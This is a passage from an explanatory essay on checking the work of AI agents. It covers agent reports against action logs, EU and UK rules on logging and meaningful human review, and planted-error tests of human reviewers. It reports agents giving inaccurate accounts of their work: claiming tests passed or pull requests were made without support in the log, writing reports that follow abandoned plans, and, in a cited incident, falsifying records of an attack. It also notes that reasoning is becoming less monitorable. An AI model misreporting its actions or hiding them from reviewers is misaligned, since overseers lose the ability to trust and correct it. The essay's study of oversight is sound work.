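F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F₁ was 0.20, and much of the shortfall came from the reports being far shorter than the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report that named four of 59 actions, all correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/59, for an F₁ of 0.13. A low score therefore means that a report can't replace the log, but the report may still be accurate.

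Some claims did lack support. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, the agent announced a new pull request, but the log showed no sign that it had created one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common this was by having a model compare claims with logs. A human coder checked 99 of the model's harder decisions and found support for only 36% of the claims, while the model had found support for 67%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the overall rate. The model erred in the agent's favor, much as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face investigation.

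The study also compared both records with the agent's plan. In the 2,646 sessions that had a usable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. To see whether reports hid such departures, the researchers calculated

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R, P and L are the sequences of steps in the report, plan and log. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose the billing agent planned to read a file, change it and run the tests. It read the file, changed it and read it again, but reported the three steps it had planned. The report matches all three planned steps but only two of the logged ones, so repair is (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

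Median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, it must fit the report at least as well as the plan does, so repair can't be positive. The stronger evidence is that in the sessions with the largest departures, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. A programmer who had read only the plan would most need an accurate report in those sessions.

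An agent's written reasoning is another record of what it was doing. This record helped in the Hugging Face case because agents often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on agents reasoning this openly.

Models' written reasoning may become less useful to reviewers. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, meaning that it is less helpful for spotting misbehavior. A model can also take a harmful step without writing down why. Reasoning can help a reviewer interpret the log, but the absence of suspicious thoughts is poor evidence that the actions were harmless.

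### Legal duties, storage and privacy

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organizations that use the system and also requires them to monitor its operation.

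These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, and who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't explicitly require hash chains or a record of what a reviewer saw. A company could therefore keep every required log and still be unable to tell whether a reviewer had enough information to judge the action they approved.

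Keeping more records costs money. An agent that performs 720 actions an hour around the clock produces about 3.2 million log entries in six months. At two kilobytes each, they take up about six gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Adding a one-megabyte screenshot to every entry brings the total to about 3.2 terabytes, and 1,200 such agents would fill nearly four petabytes. A company could save screenshots only for actions that change something, but it would have to decide in advance what is worth keeping. That is difficult because important records can look trivial at first, as the first note asking for a missing file did in May.

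A detailed log also copies whatever the agent handles, including customers' records and passwords. This makes the log a target for thieves. EU data protection law also requires organizations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. One compromise is to store sensitive contents separately and put only their fingerprints in the hash chain. The company can then delete a customer's record without breaking the chain. But a plain fingerprint of a phone number isn't safe, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the number before fingerprinting it, and deleting that value along with the record, prevents this.

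Reviewers have privacy interests too. A record of how many seconds a named reviewer spent on each prompt can help explain a mistake, but an employer could also use it to push the reviewer to work faster. The reviewer might then leave prompts open longer without reading them, which would make the log much less useful as evidence.

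## How to tell whether human review is real

A log can record that a reviewer had a prompt open for 40 seconds, but not that the reviewer read it. Several laws treat a decision differently if a person really took part in making it, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as real participation. Their tests mostly concern the reviewer's powers and working conditions. An organization still has to measure for itself whether the reviewer stops bad decisions.

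### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. Most of the billing agent's commands, such as renaming a variable, fall outside Article 22 because they don't significantly affect anyone. A decision to cut off customers who hadn't paid might well fall within it.

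Human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", according to 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, which the Spanish authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. An organization therefore can't avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on every one.

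The AEPD adds that reviewers need independence and time. A reviewer may hesitate to object if the organization has invested heavily in the system or limits how many decisions they can dispute. Its example of too little time is a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. The AEPD asks for enough time for each decision, so if a company reviewed only a sample, the rest would probably still count as fully automated.

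The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines meaningful oversight as oversight that improves the quality of decisions. A reviewer with authority, competence and all the data could still fail to improve them. But the paper expressly avoids interpreting the law, so nobody has to meet this definition.

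### Two employees in Kraków

The best-known rulings on token review concern Uber drivers in Europe whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialized team then investigated under internal protocols. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, an Amsterdam court accepted that this process showed meaningful human intervention.

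In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that its team in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation.

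The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found this enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview gives the driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacks, but it doesn't prove careful judgment, since an employee can listen and then do what the software recommends.

Both courts considered a two-person procedure, but only the appeal court insisted on evidence that the procedure had affected anyone's case. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did, as well as a description of what they are supposed to do.

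In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over other closures and suspensions. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal, that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Toby Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

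The temporary suspensions matter for any system that acts before a person reviews the case. Uber argued that a person reviewed fraud cases before drivers permanently lost their accounts. The authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, because a driver can't earn anything while it lasts.

Some systems make decisions too quickly for a person to review each one. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that the 2023 rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola also counted assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring the probability of fraud as automated decisions. The foundation WIE International has since brought a collective claim over Uber's ride offers and pay. It argues, in a document published on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, that no human intervenes and that no exception applies. If a court agrees, Uber could not easily fix the problem by adding reviewers,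 because a passenger is waiting for each ride.

### When a score settles the decision

A person may also make the final decision after a machine has effectively settled it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score, SCHUFA maintained that the bank made the decision.

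In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in the protection that Article 22 of the GDPR gives.

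"In almost all cases" means that the *override rate*, the share of automated results that people change, was low. The low rate shows how much the bank relied on the score, which was the legal question, but not whether its staff were careless. They might have checked every application and found that the scores were usually right.

### Newer rules in Britain and the EU

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Organizations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how much the decision relies on profiling.

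The British approach leaves much of the review until after someone objects. That saves reviewers' time, but an error goes uncorrected unless the person affected notices it and complains. The ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its results.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It generally doesn't require a person to judge each output.

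The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, the same postponed dates as those for logs.

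A second human reviewer, like a second automated monitor, adds less protection if they make the same mistakes as the first. If 15% of the false matches look so much like the right person that anyone would confirm them, two reviewers will still let at least 15% through.

### Weapons

US weapons policy uses "appropriate" where others say "meaningful". Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. The directive also requires realistic testing and senior officials' review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. So people may exercise judgment over a type of weapon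 or a mission without approving each target.

There is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since the mid-2010s under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The group is due to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Drafts it discussed in 2025 call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording wouldn't by itself require a human decision on each attack, because what counts as appropriate depends on the context.

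| Rule | Must a person judge each decision? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision significantly affects someone and no exception applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Usually not, but the person affected can ask for human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally not, except that two people must confirm a remote biometric match |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No |
| UN weapons convention | No binding rule on autonomous weapons |

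None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate. A company could follow all of them and still not know whether its reviewers notice errors.

### Why a rejection rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the share of actions that reviewers reject. It depends on three things at once:

R = πH + (1 − π)F

R is the rejection rate, π the share of actions that are harmful, H the reviewer's catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. Many combinations of π, H and F give the same R.

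Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and each rejects 30. One reads everything and catches nine of the harmful actions, but also rejects 21 harmless ones. The other reads nothing and rejects 30 at random to avoid looking like a rubber stamp.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected, of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Harmless actions rejected, of 990 | 21 | 29.7 |
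| Rejection rate | 3% | 3% |
| Planted errors rejected, of 50 | 45 | 1.5 |

The last row distinguishes the careful reviewer from the careless one. A planted error is an item the organization knows is wrong and mixes in with the real ones to count how many the reviewer stops. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many harmful actions the careless reviewer approved, at least until the damage appears.

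A target for rejections would make matters worse, because a careless reviewer can meet any target. A high rejection rate may also mean that the system works poorly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests override frequency as one indicator, but also treats a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly as unfit for use.

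Time per decision has a different weakness. A very short time can rule out real review, but a long one can't confirm it.

### Planted errors

Airports have used planted errors for decades. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A message appears if the screener misses it, and if the screener reports it, the screen shows that the threat was artificial and the bag can move on. This lets the airport keep a running catch rate for threats that almost never occur in practice, and gives screeners feedback that ordinary bags don't provide.

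Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers also used planted errors, with one dangerous command per person. The EDPS checklist recommends that organizations regularly plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, where this can be done without harming operators' performance or affecting the public. Zhu and Cai argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that evaluations of human oversight of AI agents should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, because the presence of an approval button shows none of these.

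Planted errors can also test the legal conditions more directly than a job description can. To test authority, a company can check whether a rejection stops the action or a manager lets it through anyway. To test competence, it can give reviewers the full record and plenty of time, then repeat the test with their usual screen and workload. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in good conditions and 20% in normal ones, they are competent but lack the time or information they need in their normal work. If they catch 20% in both, more time won't help much, and the company should look at their training or at whether a person can judge such actions at all.

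The test also has to cover false alarms, the harmless actions that a reviewer stops. To estimate how many there are, the company could ask a second person to judge a random sample of each reviewer's approvals and rejections without seeing the original decisions. The EDPS checklist similarly suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome in the sample.

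Planting ten errors is enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, but it gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If the reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%.

### What planting can distort

To plant 50 errors without making them common, a company might insert one for every 200 real actions. A reviewer who judges 120 actions an hour would need about 83 hours to see all 50. If the company put them all into a single day, errors would be much more frequent than usual. Experiments on rare targets suggest that the reviewer would catch a larger share of them, so the test would overstate ordinary performance.

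A company could instead plant one error for each of 50 reviewers. This gives an average for the group within a day or so, but it can't show which reviewers need help.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted commands. If every one tries to read the same password file, reviewers will look for that file and catch nearly all of them, while missing a harmful payment. Old incidents with the details changed make better tests, but they cover only kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. To test whether a reviewer can spot harm that builds up over 20 innocent-looking steps, the company has to plant the whole sequence rather than a single suspicious command.

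An organization that plants errors to test its reviewers has to decide whether to tell them. People who expect a test probably pay more attention, so the result may not describe how they work when nobody is testing them. But if the tests never stop, reviewers always expect one, and the share of planted errors they catch describes their normal work fairly well. Secret testing also risks a breakdown of trust when reviewers find out.

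A planted error tests only part of the process. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Because these tests used real people and objects, they also exposed failures away from the X-ray screen that projected images can't reveal. An equivalent test for agents would check whether a harmful action reaches a reviewer at all, since an allow-rule or classifier might let it run without review.

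Planted actions add little work if the company handles them well. Reading 50 of them at 30 seconds each takes 25 minutes. But if the reviewer catches 45 and investigates each for ten minutes before learning that it was a test, the investigations take seven and a half hours, during which real actions wait. So the software should reveal a planted action as soon as the reviewer rejects it. It also has to block any planted action the reviewer approves, and mark every planted action in the log so that nobody later mistakes it for a real event.

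### Whether overrides improve outcomes

Catching planted errors shows that a reviewer can recognize mistakes, but their real interventions may still do more harm than good. Suppose a missed harmful action causes 50 units of harm and a needless rejection causes one. The careful reviewer in the earlier example prevents 450 units of harm and causes 21. The careless one prevents 15 on average and causes about 30, so the company would be better off without that review even if it were free.

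The real consequences of reviewers' decisions are harder to observe, because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can see whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back to court, so the researchers used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

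An average over all those judges would have hidden the useful minority. The definition of a good outcome also matters, since a judge may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. With software agents, it is sometimes easier to find out what a rejected command would have done, because a company can run it in a sandbox.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

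His second objection is that such rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm easier to approve, because its errors seem correctable. The agency can then keep using the algorithm and blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. The people affected get little protection, and the agency and the vendor escape some of the responsibility.

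Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification. Planted-error tests would be an obvious way to get evidence about whether the oversight works.

People do sometimes catch the machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where staff saw a computed risk score for each call. For a time, a fault made the software display some wrong scores, which created an accidental planted-error test. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. However, they also had other information about the calls, and reviewers of agent commands often lack such information. The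 result weakens any claim that oversight always fails, but it is compatible with Green's position, since he wants agencies to produce this sort of evidence.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides correcting errors, people in automated systems can give reasons, slow a process down, take responsibility and treat someone with respect. The Uber driver who got an interview had an interest in being heard, whether or not interviews make Uber's fraud decisions more accurate. A catch rate doesn't measure whether a review meets that interest. But if the purpose of a review is to hear people out, the organization shouldn't present it as protection against errors.

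Requiring evidence first can also keep a good tool out of use while unaided officials go on making worse decisions, and a short trial can't show how reviewers will behave after six months. An agency could reduce both problems by running the tool alongside its existing process, planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and approving the tool for a limited time. Green's demand for public approval is harder to apply to a programmer who switches on a coding agent than to a government, but if a vendor advertises human approval as a safeguard, it is fair to ask how often the people approving actions catch errors.

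### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. She cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where early accounts emphasized operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

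A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring an automated system. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

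Planted-error results help determine who deserves the blame when reviewers miss a real error. If a company knows that its reviewers miss 80% of a certain kind of error under their normal workload, it should have expected another miss, and it chose to keep relying on them. The EDPS checklist calls for looking for root causes after a failure instead of a scapegoat, and for giving reviewers the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

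A reviewer with an 80% catch rate will miss one error in five, but an employer could use the same results to argue that someone who caught eight of ten planted errors had no excuse for missing the real one. Comparing reviewers who have the same screen and workload would be fairer. If nearly all of them miss an error, the job is probably at fault. If most of them catch it and one person approves everything unread, that person deserves some of the blame.
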